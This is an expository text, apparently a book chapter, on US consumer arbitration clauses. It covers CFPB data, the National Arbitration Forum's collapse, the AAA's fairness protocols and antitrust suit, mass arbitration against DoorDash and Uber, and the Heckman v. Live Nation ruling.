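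| Product | Contracts with an arbitration clause | Share of the market those contracts cover | Clauses with an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 15.8% | 53.0% of balances | 27.3% |
| Checking accounts | 7.7% | 44.4% of insured deposits | 26.2% |
| Prepaid cards | 92.3% | At least 82.9% of money loaded | 17.6% |
| Payday loans from shops | 83.7% | 98.5% of shops | 50.7% |
| Private student loans | 6 of 7 | Not known | 5 of 6 |
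| Mobile phone service | 7 of 8 | 99.9% of subscribers | 1 of 7 |

The payday loan figures come from at most three states, and the student loan and phone figures cover only the large companies. Ruth, with her disputed $240 roaming charge, would have had few ways to keep her right to sue, since seven of the eight big phone networks used an arbitration clause and only one of those seven let customers opt out. Cardholders had more choice, because only 10 of the 304 credit unions in the sample used an arbitration clause in their credit card contracts. A person who wanted to keep the right to sue could have found a card that preserved it.

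Hardly anyone chose a credit card for its dispute procedures. In late 2014, the CFPB surveyed 1,007 cardholders by telephone and asked why they had picked the card they used most. Nobody mentioned disputes, and when interviewers read out nine possible reasons, dispute procedures came last.

Szalai's point that few cardholders know whether they can sue also comes from this survey. The survey team compared people's answers with their contracts. Of those with an arbitration clause, 54.4 per cent did not know whether they could sue and 38.6 per cent thought they could. Fewer than 7 per cent said they could not, and even they may have been guessing, because 7.7 per cent of people without a clause gave the same answer. More than half of those with a clause believed they could join a class action. Only one respondent whose contract allowed an opt-out remembered having that option.

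Part of the trouble is that arbitration clauses are hard to read. The average card clause ran to 1,109 words and required nearly sixteen years of schooling to follow, about four more than the rest of the contract. But printing the clause more prominently may not help much. Researchers at St. John's School of Law showed 668 people a card contract with the clause in bold capitals. When asked directly, 43 per cent recognised that the contract sent disputes to arbitration, and only 14 per cent realised that it could keep a billing dispute out of court.

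### Few claims, and what class actions paid

The AAA handles most consumer finance arbitration. Between 2010 and 2012, consumers filed an average of 411 cases a year there on their own, across credit cards, bank accounts, payday loans, prepaid cards, student loans and car loans. About 25 cases a year involved consumer claims of $1,000 or less. Arbitration clauses in credit card contracts alone covered around 80 million people.

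Consumers rarely bring individual claims in court either, so arbitration is less clearly to blame for these low numbers than Estlund's comparison suggests it is in employment. In 2012, in places with a combined population of about 85 million, consumers filed fewer than 870 small-claims cases against the main card issuers, while the issuers filed more than 41,000 of their own, nearly all to collect debts. In federal court, consumers brought about 1,150 individual cases a year involving five of the products. In the survey, 57 per cent of people said they would cancel their card if the company refused to remove a fee they knew to be wrong, and about 2 per cent said they would think of a lawyer or a lawsuit.

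So the right that mattered most was the right to have someone else sue on a customer's behalf, and the companies behaved as if they knew it. Card issuers with arbitration clauses asked the court to send the case to arbitration in about two-thirds of 40 class actions, but in only eight of 140 individual suits.

Class actions paid consumers far more in total than arbitration did. The CFPB examined 419 federal class settlements in consumer finance that judges approved between 2008 and 2012, worth about $540 million a year in total. In the cases with usable records, companies had paid or agreed to pay class members $1.1 billion in cash, and at least 34 million people stood to receive a share. That averages roughly $32 each, close to the $30.22 the Concepcions sought, although the two totals come from slightly different sets of cases.

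Consumers who won in arbitration did far better individually. In the cases filed in 2010 and 2011 with a known ruling, arbitrators awarded 32 consumers a total of $172,433, an average of about $5,400. They also reduced 46 people's debts by a total of $189,107. Companies won 227 of the 244 rulings on their own claims, for a total of $2.8 million. Their high win rate is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because people often do owe the debt, and in 60 of those cases the consumer never took part.

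Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB's Final Arbitration Study* (2015), a reply from a law firm that defends arbitration clauses, argued that the Bureau's data were favourable to arbitration. Arbitrations decided on documents alone typically took four months, and those with telephone hearings took five. Class settlements took a median of 560 days to win final approval. Only about 15 per cent of class actions filed between 2010 and 2012 had produced an approved class settlement by the end of the Bureau's review. Where customers had to submit a claim to be paid, the median claim rate was 8 per cent. Lawyers received 24 per cent of the cash that companies paid out.

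Johnston and Zywicki (2015) raised a better objection in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Arbitration Study*. They argued that most arbitrations in which the consumer gets something end in a private settlement, and that the Bureau had no figures on what those settlements paid. The Bureau was therefore comparing class settlements with arbitrators' awards, when it should have compared them with private settlements reached in arbitration.

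The missing data could not close the gap. Even if companies had settled all 411 cases that consumers filed each year by paying the average claim of about $27,000 in full, consumers would have received around $11 million a year, compared with some $220 million a year in cash from class settlements. Only refunds that companies made before anyone filed, to avoid arbitration, could make up the difference. Nobody has counted these refunds, and companies would presumably have made many of them anyway to avoid small-claims court.

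### Four banks drop their clauses

Customers can avoid arbitration by switching banks only if some banks do not require it. In 2005 a group of cardholders filed an antitrust suit, *Ross v. Bank of America*, alleging that lawyers for the largest card issuers had met repeatedly from 1999 and agreed that their clients would all adopt arbitration clauses with class waivers. In late 2009 Bank of America, Capital One, Chase and HSBC settled by agreeing to remove the clauses from their card contracts for three and a half years.

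When the four banks dropped their arbitration clauses, the share of card balances under such clauses fell from 95.1 to 48.0 per cent between 2009 and 2010, although Rutledge and Drahozal attribute part of the drop to the National Arbitration Forum, a large provider that had just stopped taking consumer cases. The CFPB calculated that if the four banks had kept their clauses, coverage at the end of 2013 would have been 93.6 per cent instead of 53.

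Citigroup, Discover and American Express did not settle. After a trial in 2014, a federal judge ruled that the cardholders had not proved a conspiracy, and an appeals court upheld the ruling the next year. Companies can adopt the same clause independently, especially when each sees that the others have one and have lost no customers over it. Whether or not the companies had conspired, the result for a cardholder in 2009 was much the same. Evidence in the case also showed that an opt-out had done little for Discover's customers, since fewer than one in a thousand had used it.

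The settlement let the Bureau test the main economic argument for arbitration clauses, which is that they save companies money and competition makes companies pass some of the savings on in lower prices. If that is right, prices should have risen at the banks that gave up their clauses. Because card prices in 2010 were moving for other reasons, including a recession and a new federal law on card fees, the Bureau used a "difference-in-differences" method, which compares the change in prices at one group of companies with the change at another over the same period. If the yearly cost of a $100 balance rose from $15 to $16 at banks that dropped their clauses, and from $14 to $15 at banks that made no change, the method would attribute none of the increase to dropping the clauses.

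The Bureau found no statistically significant sign that prices had risen at the banks that dropped their arbitration clauses, and it did not find that those banks had lent less. It used monthly account records from a database that covers an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the card market.

This is good evidence against large savings for customers, but it can't rule out small ones. The banks had given up their clauses for a fixed period, and a bank that expects its clause back in three years may not bother to change its prices. The sums were also small relative to the market. Americans then owed roughly $800 billion on their cards. Even if all $540 million a year in class settlements had come from card issuers, it would have amounted to about seven cents a year on each $100 of debt, too little to detect among ordinary movements in interest rates. The small sums also weaken the case for the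 clauses, because a cardholder who gave up class actions could have gained only a few cents per $100 in return.

None of the four banks had restored its arbitration clause by February 2015. Chase did so in 2019. Like Bank of America in 1992, it sent existing cardholders a notice, but this time they could reject the clause and keep their accounts by mailing a letter before a deadline.

### The largest companies

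Arbitration clauses spread well beyond finance. In 2019 Szalai searched court papers and the internet for consumer contracts used by the Fortune 100 and found that 81 of the companies, or their subsidiaries, had used arbitration clauses. Seventy-eight of the 81 had class waivers.

*Concepcion* seems to have encouraged the use of arbitration clauses, though not in every industry. Ryan Miller, whose work Horton summarises, checked old versions of the online terms of 100 large consumer businesses and found arbitration clauses in 21 in about 2008, 41 a few years later and 66 by 2018. By contrast, the number of card issuers using a clause was 67 at the end of both 2012 and 2013.

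Horton's study, also the source of the Fortune 500 figures for employment, is the most detailed account of what the clauses contain. He looked for one consumer clause and one employment clause from each company, mostly in court filings, because lawyers who ask a judge to enforce a clause nearly always attach the full text. He recorded 66 features of each clause. Of the 582 clauses that people had no chance to negotiate, 317 were in consumer contracts.

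By this count, 63 per cent of the Fortune 500 used arbitration clauses with at least some consumers. The figure is 82 per cent without the 112 companies that sell only to other businesses, and it reaches 100 per cent in seven industries, including telecommunications, transport, and food and drug stores. Horton found that 71 per cent of the top 100 companies used such clauses, ten percentage points lower than Szalai's figure, so at least one of the two searches probably missed or misclassified some companies.

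Both counts can suggest that arbitration clauses cover more transactions than they do. *Time* magazine reported Szalai's count with the headline claim that 81 of the largest companies would not let customers take them to court. But Horton's count includes Hewlett-Packard because of an arbitration clause in the rules of a prize draw, even though the company's ordinary sales terms let customers sue. The clause in McDonald's online terms does not bind someone who buys a burger at the counter. Horton estimates that a fifth of his consumer contracts apply only to a narrow activity of this kind.

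As with jobs, how much choice consumers have depends on the industry. All six home builders in the Fortune 500 use arbitration clauses, but at least 194 other builders are in business. Consumers have much less choice in home internet, because every Fortune 500 provider requires arbitration and about 70 million Americans can buy from only one company.

Of the consumer clauses, 49 per cent contained none of the harsh terms Horton looked for, 28 per cent required the customer to pay part of the arbitrator's fee, 25 per cent named a city or state for the hearing that might be far from the customer's home, and 14 per cent shortened the time for bringing a claim. Across all 582 clauses, 78 per cent let the arbitrator, instead of a judge, decide whether the arbitration agreement was valid. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 2010. It weakens courts' power to refuse unfair clauses, because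 a customer who objects that a clause is unfair will usually have to argue this before the arbitrator whom the clause appoints.

Opt-out clauses were rare, as in employment, and some were carelessly written. Dreyer's, an ice cream maker, told visitors to its website that they could decline arbitration but not how to do so. Under Duke Energy's terms, customers who opted out of the arbitration provision would still be bound by the rest of the arbitration agreement.

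### A streaming trial and a death at a restaurant

An arbitration clause can also cover far more than the purchase it came with. In October 2023 Kanokporn Tangsuan, a doctor, died of an allergic reaction after eating at an Irish pub in Disney Springs, a shopping and dining complex at Disney's resort in Florida. Her husband, Jeffrey Piccolo, sued the pub and Disney, alleging that the staff had assured the couple her food was free of allergens.

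In 2024 Disney asked the court to send Piccolo's claim against it to arbitration. Several years earlier he had signed up for a free trial of Disney+, the company's streaming service, and its terms required arbitration of disputes with Disney and its affiliates. Disney also relied on terms he had accepted when he used its website to buy theme park tickets.

It is hard to see how a person in Piccolo's place could have protected himself. Even if he had read all the streaming terms, compared them with a competitor's and decided that arbitration was a fair way to settle a subscription dispute, he would have had no reason to think about food allergies or a restaurant that Disney did not own. The California judges in *Badie* had based their decision on a similar question about what customers could have had in mind when they agreed.

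After newspapers and broadcasters reported the story in August 2024, Disney withdrew its request and let the case go ahead in court. No judge ruled on whether the streaming terms applied, so the question remains open for other companies. Horton calls such clauses "infinite" because they cover disputes unrelated to the contract that contains them, and he found 208 among his 582.

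## The National Arbitration Forum and the providers' fairness rules

A company that writes an arbitration clause usually also names the organisation that will run the cases, and its customers accept the clause and the organisation together. In the late 1990s and 2000s, many credit card issuers named the National Arbitration Forum, a for-profit company in Minnesota that became the country's largest provider of debt-collection arbitration.

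### How the Forum got its cases

The Forum started in 1986 as a subsidiary of Equilaw, a dispute-resolution firm. Edward Anderson, who later ran it, had been a lawyer at ITT Consumer Financial, a lender that sent its disputes with borrowers to the Forum. Card issuers followed. *The Arbitration Trap* (O'Donnell, 2007), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, says that First USA Bank began requiring arbitration in early 1998. Within about two years, the bank had filed more than 50,000 claims against its customers, who had filed four against the bank. First USA paid the Forum $5.3 million between January 1998 and November 1999.

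By 2006 the Forum was handling 214,000 debt claims a year, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Complaint*, a 2009 lawsuit that quotes the company's internal documents. The Forum employed a Vice President of Clause Placement, whose sales staff earned commission for persuading companies to write the Forum into their contracts. Other staff earned commission when those companies filed claims. One presentation to a lender repeated a comment from customer service staff about arbitration: "You have all the leverage and the customer really has little choice". The Forum told the public on its website that it was not affiliated with any party.

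### From claim to award

A creditor, usually through a debt-collection law firm, filed a claim with the Forum and was responsible for notifying the customer. The Forum's staff chose the arbitrators and sent them claims in batches. If the customer had not replied, the arbitrator decided from the creditor's papers. In the files that congressional staff read for the House Domestic Policy Subcommittee's *Arbitration Abuse* (2009), these papers were statements by the creditor, usually through its lawyer, and at most a final bill that did not list the charges. The arbitrator generally gave no reasons unless someone had paid for them in advance, which in one case cost $1,500. The creditor could then ask a court to confirm the award.

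O'Donnell describes the case of Troy Cornock, a New Hampshire man whom the card issuer MBNA pursued over an account in his name. Cornock wrote to the Forum that his former wife had opened it without his knowledge. The Forum mailed its reply to the address he had shared with her. The arbitrator twice asked MBNA for an application or a receipt with Cornock's signature. MBNA sent neither, but in March 2002 the arbitrator awarded it $9,446.85. The court papers also went to the old address, and when Cornock did not appear, the court confirmed the award. He learned of the judgment in 2005 and hired a lawyer. A judge then threw out MBNA's case because there was no proof that he had ever agreed to the card contract or to arbitration.

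Cornock escaped because he challenged the agreement itself. A court would have helped him much less if he had signed the contract and complained only that the arbitrator had accepted poor evidence.

Each side could remove one arbitrator from a case. This right was of little use to a customer with a single case and no access to arbitrators' records, but a creditor with thousands of cases could use it against the same arbitrator every time. Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor, awarded a cardholder $48,000 and was then removed from about a dozen other cases involving the same card company. She resigned, citing "apparent systematic bias in favor of the financial services industry". In Maine, an arbitrator who dismissed many defective claims received no more cases there. The Forum said a new written rule excluded him because he was not a Maine attorney.

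### What a 94 per cent win rate means

Almost everything known about the Forum's results comes from California, which has required arbitration providers to publish data on consumer cases since 2003. The Forum at first argued that federal law overrode the requirement, then posted each case on a separate page. O'Donnell's team assembled the pages into a database of 33,948 cases up to March 2007. Consumers had filed 118 of them. Of the 33,948 cases, 14,654 ended without an arbitrator, mostly because the parties settled, the creditor dropped the claim, or the claim lapsed. The remaining 19,294 ended as follows.

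| How the case ended | Cases | Business won | Consumer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on documents | 16,056 | 16,054 | 2 |
| Decision after a hearing | 2,019 | 1,991 | 28 |
| Dismissal | 772 | 21 | 751 |
| Settlement | 447 | 25 | 0 |
| All | 19,294 | 18,091 (93.8%) | 781 (4.0%) |

Almost all the consumers' wins were dismissals. Arbitrators ruled on about 18,000 claims, and consumers won 30 of them. One arbitrator, Joseph Nardulli, signed 68 awards on a single day in January 2007 and gave the creditors everything they had asked for, nearly $1 million.

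The data have serious limits. They cover one state, and the Forum compiled them itself. House staff later discovered that the Forum had left out thousands of cases, including those filed by the debt buyer Columbia Credit Services. The records do not separate contested claims from uncontested ones, and they cannot show how many people owed the money.

The Forum argued in its defence that lenders did just as well in court. It said that they won 93.8 per cent of debt cases in arbitration and over 96 per cent in court, according to American Banker's *Minnesota Files Lawsuit Against Arbitration Company*. The best test of that argument used cases from another provider, the AAA. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *Creditor Claims in Arbitration and in Court*, a 2009 study led by the law professor Christopher Drahozal, found that creditors won something in 86.2 per cent of the debt claims they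 filed individually and 97.1 per cent of those that a single debt buyer filed in bulk. Creditors won something in 98.4 to 100 per cent of comparable judgments in Oklahoma and Virginia state courts and in federal student loan suits.

Most people who receive a debt claim never answer it, whether in arbitration or in court. Between 2 and 15 per cent of consumers responded in the bulk AAA programme, and between 7 and 41 per cent in court. A 94 per cent win rate for creditors is therefore not evidence of a biased arbitrator. But the study left out the Forum's cases, and an average win rate reveals little about the few people who, like Cornock, had a defence.

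The House staff's evidence bears more directly on the Forum's arbitrators. The staff compared 230 California claims from one debt buyer that were identical except for the debtor, the amount and the date of default. Two arbitrators dismissed all 58 of theirs, and three others granted all 172 of theirs in full. In 160 of the claims, the creditor had taken more than 120 days to notify the customer, and the Forum's rules allowed an arbitrator to dismiss a claim for such a delay. According to the staff's table, 112 of those still ended in awards.

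The staff had searched for inconsistent results, so these files cannot establish how often they occurred. They do show that the outcome could depend entirely on which arbitrator the Forum's staff picked. It is less certain whether the Forum steered cases towards arbitrators who granted claims. In O'Donnell's data, the two who dismissed claims had still received just under 600 California cases each, though the three who granted them had received more, between 743 and 901 each.

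### The Minnesota suit and what the Forum's owners owned

On 14 July 2009 Lori Swanson, Minnesota's attorney general, sued the Forum for consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising. Her main allegation was that Accretive, a New York investment group, had stakes in both the company that administered the Forum's cases and a debt collector. She said that funds run by Accretive had paid $42 million in June 2007 for 40 per cent of the administrator, Forthright, and that the group owned 68.7 per cent of the collector, Axiant, which worked closely with the law firm Mann Bracken. In 2006, Mann Bracken and a firm that later merged with it filed 125,000 of the Forum's 214,000 claims, or 58 per cent.

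If the allegations were right, one group of investors profited from both collecting the debts and running the forum that ruled on them. Swanson quoted a November 2006 email in which the Forum's Michael Kelly wrote that he could not "overstate our concern over the Mann Bracken relationship". Kelly proposed a new fund so that no public information would connect Accretive with the Forum.

But these ties cannot explain the California results. Accretive's funds bought their stake in June 2007, three months after O'Donnell's data end, and the House staff's files also predate the purchase. The Forum produced those results when its only link to the creditors was that they chose it and paid its fees.

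The two sides settled within three days. The Forum admitted nothing and agreed to stop accepting new consumer cases by 24 July. Kelly blamed legal costs, the economy and uncertainty about future legislation. The Star Tribune's *In major settlement, St. Louis Park company agrees to stop handling consumer* (2009) reported that he also said the complaint did not allege unfair proceedings. That was largely true, since Swanson had sued over what the Forum told the public about its independence. No court ruled on her allegations.

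On 23 July the AAA announced that it too would stop taking most consumer debt cases filed by companies, except where the consumer had agreed to arbitrate after the dispute arose. This in effect made consent after the dispute a condition of using the country's best-known provider for card, phone and consumer finance debts. The Forum warned, in MPR News' *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* (2009), that people without lawyers would now face complicated procedures in overcrowded courts. Judging by the Searle figures, they probably lost about as often in court as in arbitration. But court files are public, and someone wronged by a judge can appeal.

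### Contracts that named a closed forum

After the Forum's exit, many contracts still named it. Section 5 of the FAA allows a court to appoint an arbitrator if there is "a lapse in the naming of an arbitrator". Judges disagreed about whether that covered the collapse of an entire provider, and many asked whether the named forum had been an essential part of the agreement or only a detail.

In *Ranzy v. Tijerina* (2010), a federal appeals court in the South refused to send a borrower to arbitration because her contract allowed arbitration only at the Forum. In *Khan v. Dell* (2012), another appeals court ruled 2–1 that a judge could appoint a replacement in a computer buyer's case, even though the clause named the Forum exclusively. The appeals court in Chicago also allowed a replacement in a payday lender's case, *Green v. U.S. Cash Advance* (2013).

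Replacing the arbitrator makes sense for two merchants who wanted arbitration and happened to name a body that has since closed. It is harder to justify for a borrower who never chose arbitration. She ends up before someone neither side named because a judge presumes she cared more about avoiding court than about who would decide her case.

### The employment and consumer protocols

By the time the Forum collapsed, the AAA had been applying fairness standards to its own cases for over a decade. A task force of employer, worker, civil liberties and arbitration groups issued the Employment Due Process Protocol in May 1995. A committee that the AAA had convened, with members from government agencies and consumer groups, issued the Consumer Due Process Protocol in April 1998. Both call for independent arbitrators, reasonable costs, a right to be represented and the same remedies a court could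 order. The consumer version also calls for a reasonably convenient hearing location and the right to use a small-claims court instead.

The protocols cover consent in much less detail. The members of the employment task force could not agree on whether an employer may require a worker to accept arbitration before any dispute exists, so they took no position on timing and agreed only that workers should know what they are agreeing to. The consumer protocol requires clear notice of the clause and its consequences, but it does not require that the customer be able to refuse. A phone company can comply in full and still give Ruth, who disputes a $240 charge, no way to keep her account without the clause. Neither protocol meets Senator Walsh's objection, because both make arbitration fairer but still allow it to be compulsory.

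The AAA enforces the consumer protocol by deciding which cases to take. *Taking the mystery out of filing an AAA consumer arbitration claim* (Newhall and Currie, 2021) explains that when someone files a claim, AAA staff check whether the company's clause meets the protocol. If it doesn't, and the company will not waive or change the offending term, the AAA can decline the case, and either side may then go to court. Since 2014, companies have also had to submit their clauses to a public registry and pay a fee, according to *A Guide to Understanding the American Arbitration Association's Consumer Due Process Protocol* (Shoneck and Currie, 2024).

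Drahozal and Samantha Zyontz studied how well this worked in 301 AAA consumer cases that ended in an award between April and December 2007. Drahozal (2011) gave the results to a Senate committee in *Statement for the Record*. When the cases were filed, 76.6 per cent of the clauses complied fully. In 98.2 per cent of the cases that the AAA had to review, the clause either complied or had a fault that the AAA noticed and dealt with. In 2007 the AAA also turned away at least 85 consumer cases, and probably at least 129 (9.4 per cent of its consumer caseload), because of violations. Over the years, more than 150 businesses had waived or rewritten terms after a review.

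Drahozal argues that a provider biased towards business would be unlikely to behave this way, and his argument is reasonable. Refusing cases cost the AAA fees, and few of the customers it protected would have known about the violation. He also cites research by Lisa Bingham and Shimon Sarraf suggesting that claimants won more often after the employment protocol took effect.

The 98.2 per cent figure covers only cases that reached an award, so it leaves out anyone the clause deterred from filing. Someone who reads that the hearing will be in another state, or that she must pay half the arbitrator's fee, may never file, and before the registry existed the AAA would not have seen her clause. The protocol also does not prohibit class waivers, so a clause could contain one and still count as compliant. Every phone and credit card clause in the sample had one. The AAA's lawyer Eric Tuchmann said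 in 2009 that employers usually made the changes it asked for, but that results with consumer businesses were more mixed.

### When the provider polices itself

An arbitration provider's rules have the most force when a court backs them up. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, lists mistakes that can lead the AAA to refuse a business's cases, such as failing to register its arbitration clause or pay the registry fee. In 2023 and 2025, a federal appeals court in the South held that companies whose cases the AAA had refused for such reasons could not make their customers arbitrate. A business that ignores the AAA's rules can therefore lose the ability to enforce its clause, which is a much stronger incentive to comply than a reprimand from the AAA.

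The AAA's fairness rules apply only to businesses that name the AAA or adopt its rules. The Forum also published principles of fairness, and claimed that its procedures met or exceeded those of the courts. Its own rule required creditors to notify customers promptly, yet its staff passed on 160 late claims in the files that Congress examined. The AAA sometimes gave up revenue to enforce its rules, but nobody outside the Forum could make it do the same. *Diffusing Disputes*, an article by the law professor Judith Resnik, reports that a 2013 study found that only 11 of 26 providers had filed any of the data that California required, with the AAA among the most diligent.

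Businesses also have far more say over the rules than consumers do. When the AAA proposed changes in 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Proposed AAA Consumer and Employment Arbitration Rules* (2025) asked it to review each clause only once and called the new annual registry fee a trap for the unwary. These are ordinary requests from a trade group, but the businesses it represents decide whether the AAA gets the work. Their influence matters more now that the AAA also offers an AI arbitrator under rules it writes.

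### The antitrust suit against the AAA

In May 2025 Stephanie Stephens, an Arizona consumer, sued the AAA in federal court, proposing a class action for people whose contracts name it as their only forum. She and three other consumers allege that it has illegally monopolised consumer arbitration. According to their figures, quoted in Public Citizen's *Federal court denies AAA's motion to dismiss claim that it violated antitrust*, the AAA received 94 per cent of the consumer cases filed between 2010 and 2024, and its rival JAMS received 5 per cent. They say the AAA won that share by charging businesses too little, capping arbitrators' pay and offering rules and results that businesses like. They also say that consumers got a favourable result in 27 per cent of AAA cases and 40 per cent of JAMS cases.

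The AAA argues that consumer arbitration is not a separate market, because consumers have many other ways to settle disputes, and that the plaintiffs have not shown predatory pricing. In March 2026 Judge John Tuchi let the case proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so he did not decide whether the AAA is a monopoly or whether its arbitrators are biased.

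The gap in win rates has the same weakness as the Forum's figures. JAMS handles few consumer cases, and they may be larger or stronger. Drahozal and Zyontz found that consumers won something in 53.3 per cent of the claims they took to an award at the AAA in 2007. That is about twice the rate Stephens alleges, but the two figures cover different years and may count wins differently.

A victory for Stephens might not help consumers much either. Businesses choose the provider, so providers compete mainly to please businesses. The Forum grew that way, using commissions and sales presentations. A provider with 94 per cent of the market can at least refuse a bad clause with little fear of losing the company's business, though the company's customers have no real alternative either.

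In April 2026 the AAA asked Tuchi to reconsider, saying that a lawsuit based on the template clauses on its website posed "massive risks" to millions of contracts (Varona, 2026, *Arbitration Assoc. Says Monopoly Suit Poses 'Massive Risks'*). By November it had again asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the plaintiffs want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into (Law360, *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*). Because the AAA is not a party to those contracts, it can refuse a case but cannot give a customer a choice that her phone company left out of the contract.

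## Mass arbitration and the fees that businesses agreed to pay

The AAA cannot rewrite a company's contract, but it can charge the company fees. Both of its fairness protocols call for reasonable costs, and its fee schedules made the business pay most of them. Companies had legal reasons to accept these fees. Courts had refused to enforce some agreements that charged workers heavily for the arbitrator, and in 2000 the California Supreme Court required any employer that imposed arbitration to cover the costs a worker would not face in court.

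These fees help a single claimant a little. If Ruth files over her $240 roaming charge, the phone company owes the arbitration provider more than $240 before anyone reads her complaint, so refunding her is cheaper. Companies could ignore the expense while only a few hundred consumers a year filed. Then, in about 2018, lawyers for workers and consumers began filing thousands of near-identical claims at once, a tactic known as mass arbitration. A class waiver does not stop it, because each person arbitrates alone, as the contract requires.

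### 5,010 couriers at $1,900 each

In August and September 2019 the law firm Keller Lenkner filed 6,250 claims with the AAA against DoorDash, a food delivery company. The couriers said that DoorDash had wrongly classified them as independent contractors, denying them employee protections. Under the AAA's rules, the filing fees for each claim were $300 for the courier and $1,900 for the company. The couriers paid more than $1.2 million. DoorDash owed nearly $12 million. On the day the first part was due, its lawyers replied that the filings had "significant deficiencies" and that DoorDash would not pay, and the AAA closed the files.

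The rule that the business pays had therefore given it a way to stop the cases. The couriers went to court to enforce the clause that DoorDash had written. In February 2020, in *Abernathy v. DoorDash, Inc.*, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ordered the company to begin arbitration immediately with the 5,010 couriers who had sworn that they clicked through the agreement. DoorDash owed $1,900 for each courier before any hearing, or roughly $9.5 million in total, as Quartz reported.

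DoorDash had asked Alsup to wait for a state court to approve a class settlement that different lawyers had negotiated for many of the same couriers. DoorDash had earlier tried to get that class action dismissed, arguing that the couriers had promised to arbitrate. Alsup wrote that the company "now blanches at the cost of the filing fees it agreed to pay", and added: "This hypocrisy will not be blessed, at least by this order." He also noted that couriers who wanted to leave the class settlement would each have to send an original ink signature, which he saw as an attempt to make leaving as hard as possible.

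By then DoorDash had changed its arbitration provider. Its lawyers had approached the International Institute for Conflict Prevention & Resolution (CPR) in May 2019 about the fees for mass filings. CPR sent them a draft of new rules in October, they sent back comments and recommendations on a later draft, and CPR published the final version on 4 November. DoorDash then made couriers click through a contract naming CPR before they could sign in for work, though it told Alsup that they could opt out and stay with the AAA. CPR had marked its emails with the lawyers confidential, but Alsup refused to seal them because the public could use them to judge how impartial CPR was.

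Companies have a reasonable complaint about the fees. The Atlantic Legal Foundation sides with business, and its *ALF Urges Supreme Court To Enforce Arbitration Agreements* describes simultaneous filings as a way to force settlements through up-front charges. If half of the 5,010 claims had been worthless, DoorDash would still have owed $1,900 on each, so it would have saved money by paying any of those couriers $1,000 to drop the claim. Some of the filings were poor. Alsup turned away 869 of the 5,879 couriers before him, about 15 per cent, because they had not shown which agreement they had accepted. He also made Keller Lenkner liable for DoorDash's costs if it had overstated its authority to act for the rest. That discourages a firm from filing for people who never hired it, but not from filing weak claims for its actual clients.

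### Uber and Amazon

Uber faced the same problem on a larger scale. Before going public in 2019, it disclosed that more than 60,000 drivers had filed or threatened arbitration over their status, and that settling with most of them would cost between $146 million and $170 million, or roughly $3,000 a driver before deducting lawyers' fees.

Uber then faced claims from its customers after its food delivery service stopped charging delivery fees on orders from Black-owned restaurants in 2020. A law firm filed some 31,000 claims for customers who called this discrimination, and the AAA's arbitration fees could have reached about $91 million. Uber sued the AAA in New York, arguing that the fees bore no relation to the cost of handling 31,000 nearly identical claims. The argument had some force, but the courts declined to block the fees. An appeals court held in 2022 that they resulted from Uber's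 decision to bar customers from bringing claims as a group.

Amazon removed the arbitration clause from its customer terms in 2021, after customers had filed about 75,000 claims alleging that its voice assistant, Alexa, recorded them without permission. The company faced tens of millions of dollars in arbitration fees. Its terms now send disputes to the courts around its Seattle headquarters. Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam, dropped its clause in 2024. Other companies kept their clauses and looked for ways to reduce the fees.

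### New prices, batches and test cases

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) reduced these fees for businesses. Since January 2024, it has treated 25 or more similar claims from the same or cooperating lawyers as a mass filing. The two sides together pay a flat fee of about $11,000 to open the filing, of which the business pays roughly $8,000. A "process arbitrator" first checks whether the filings are in order. Fees for each case come later, and the fee per case falls as the number of cases rises. JAMS adopted similar rules for 75 or more claims a few months later. Under the AAA's new terms, DoorDash's opening bill would have been about $8,000 instead of $9.5 million. The AAA could make the change without the couriers' consent because arbitration clauses commonly adopt whatever rules the provider has in force when a claim is filed.

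Companies also rewrote their arbitration clauses. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Mass Arbitration Rules, Backs California Class Actions* lists terms that require test cases before other claims can proceed and terms that shift fees onto people who bring frivolous claims. Other terms limit how many claims can proceed at once. Verizon's clause allowed ten at a time, and a federal judge in California refused to enforce it in 2022, observing that resolving 2,712 customers' claims would take about 156 years.

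Test cases are a sensible idea because deciding a few cases first can save everyone time when thousands of people ask the same question. Federal courts do this when many people sue over the same product. Much depends, however, on whether the results bind people who had no part in those cases.

### Ticketmaster's rules in court

In 2021 ticket buyers were suing Live Nation, the largest American concert promoter, and its subsidiary Ticketmaster over prices. The companies had asked a court to send each buyer to individual arbitration, and they foresaw that winning this request might bring thousands of arbitration claims. New Era ADR, a new arbitration provider, offered protection from that risk for an annual subscription. Live Nation became its first subscriber on 21 June, and New Era published its rules for mass cases later that day. Ticketmaster added those rules to its website terms on 2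 July.

Suppose Ruth had bought a concert ticket and filed the fortieth claim against Live Nation. New Era would have put her in a group under one arbitrator, who would first decide three test cases, one picked by the buyers' lawyers, one by the company and one by a method the arbitrator chose. Those rulings would be precedent for her case. She could not take part in the test cases, and because they were confidential, she might learn the result only when Live Nation used it against her. To leave the group, she would have to wait until after a settlement conference and then show that her case had no issue in common with the test cases, whose records she could not see.

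The three buyers in the test cases would have done little better. They had ten pages for a complaint, about five for closing arguments and no right to obtain Live Nation's documents. The company's brief on appeal, which dealt only with preliminary questions, was 82 pages long. Live Nation could appeal to a panel at JAMS if the arbitrator ordered it to change its conduct, but the buyers could not appeal if the arbitrator refused to order this.

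Ruth would also have had trouble avoiding these terms. They covered past purchases and bound anyone who kept using the website, which buyers often had to do to use tickets they had already paid for. Ticketmaster sells the tickets for almost all concerts at large venues, so refusing the terms generally meant missing the concert.

In *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to enforce the clause. Judge William Fletcher gave two reasons. First, the clause was unconscionable under California's ordinary contract law, in how Ticketmaster imposed it and what it contained, and the FAA leaves ordinary contract law in place. Second, New Era's rules gave Ticketmaster much of the benefit of a class action while denying buyers its protections, such as notice, adequate representation and a right to opt out. The court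 did not decide whether New Era was biased.

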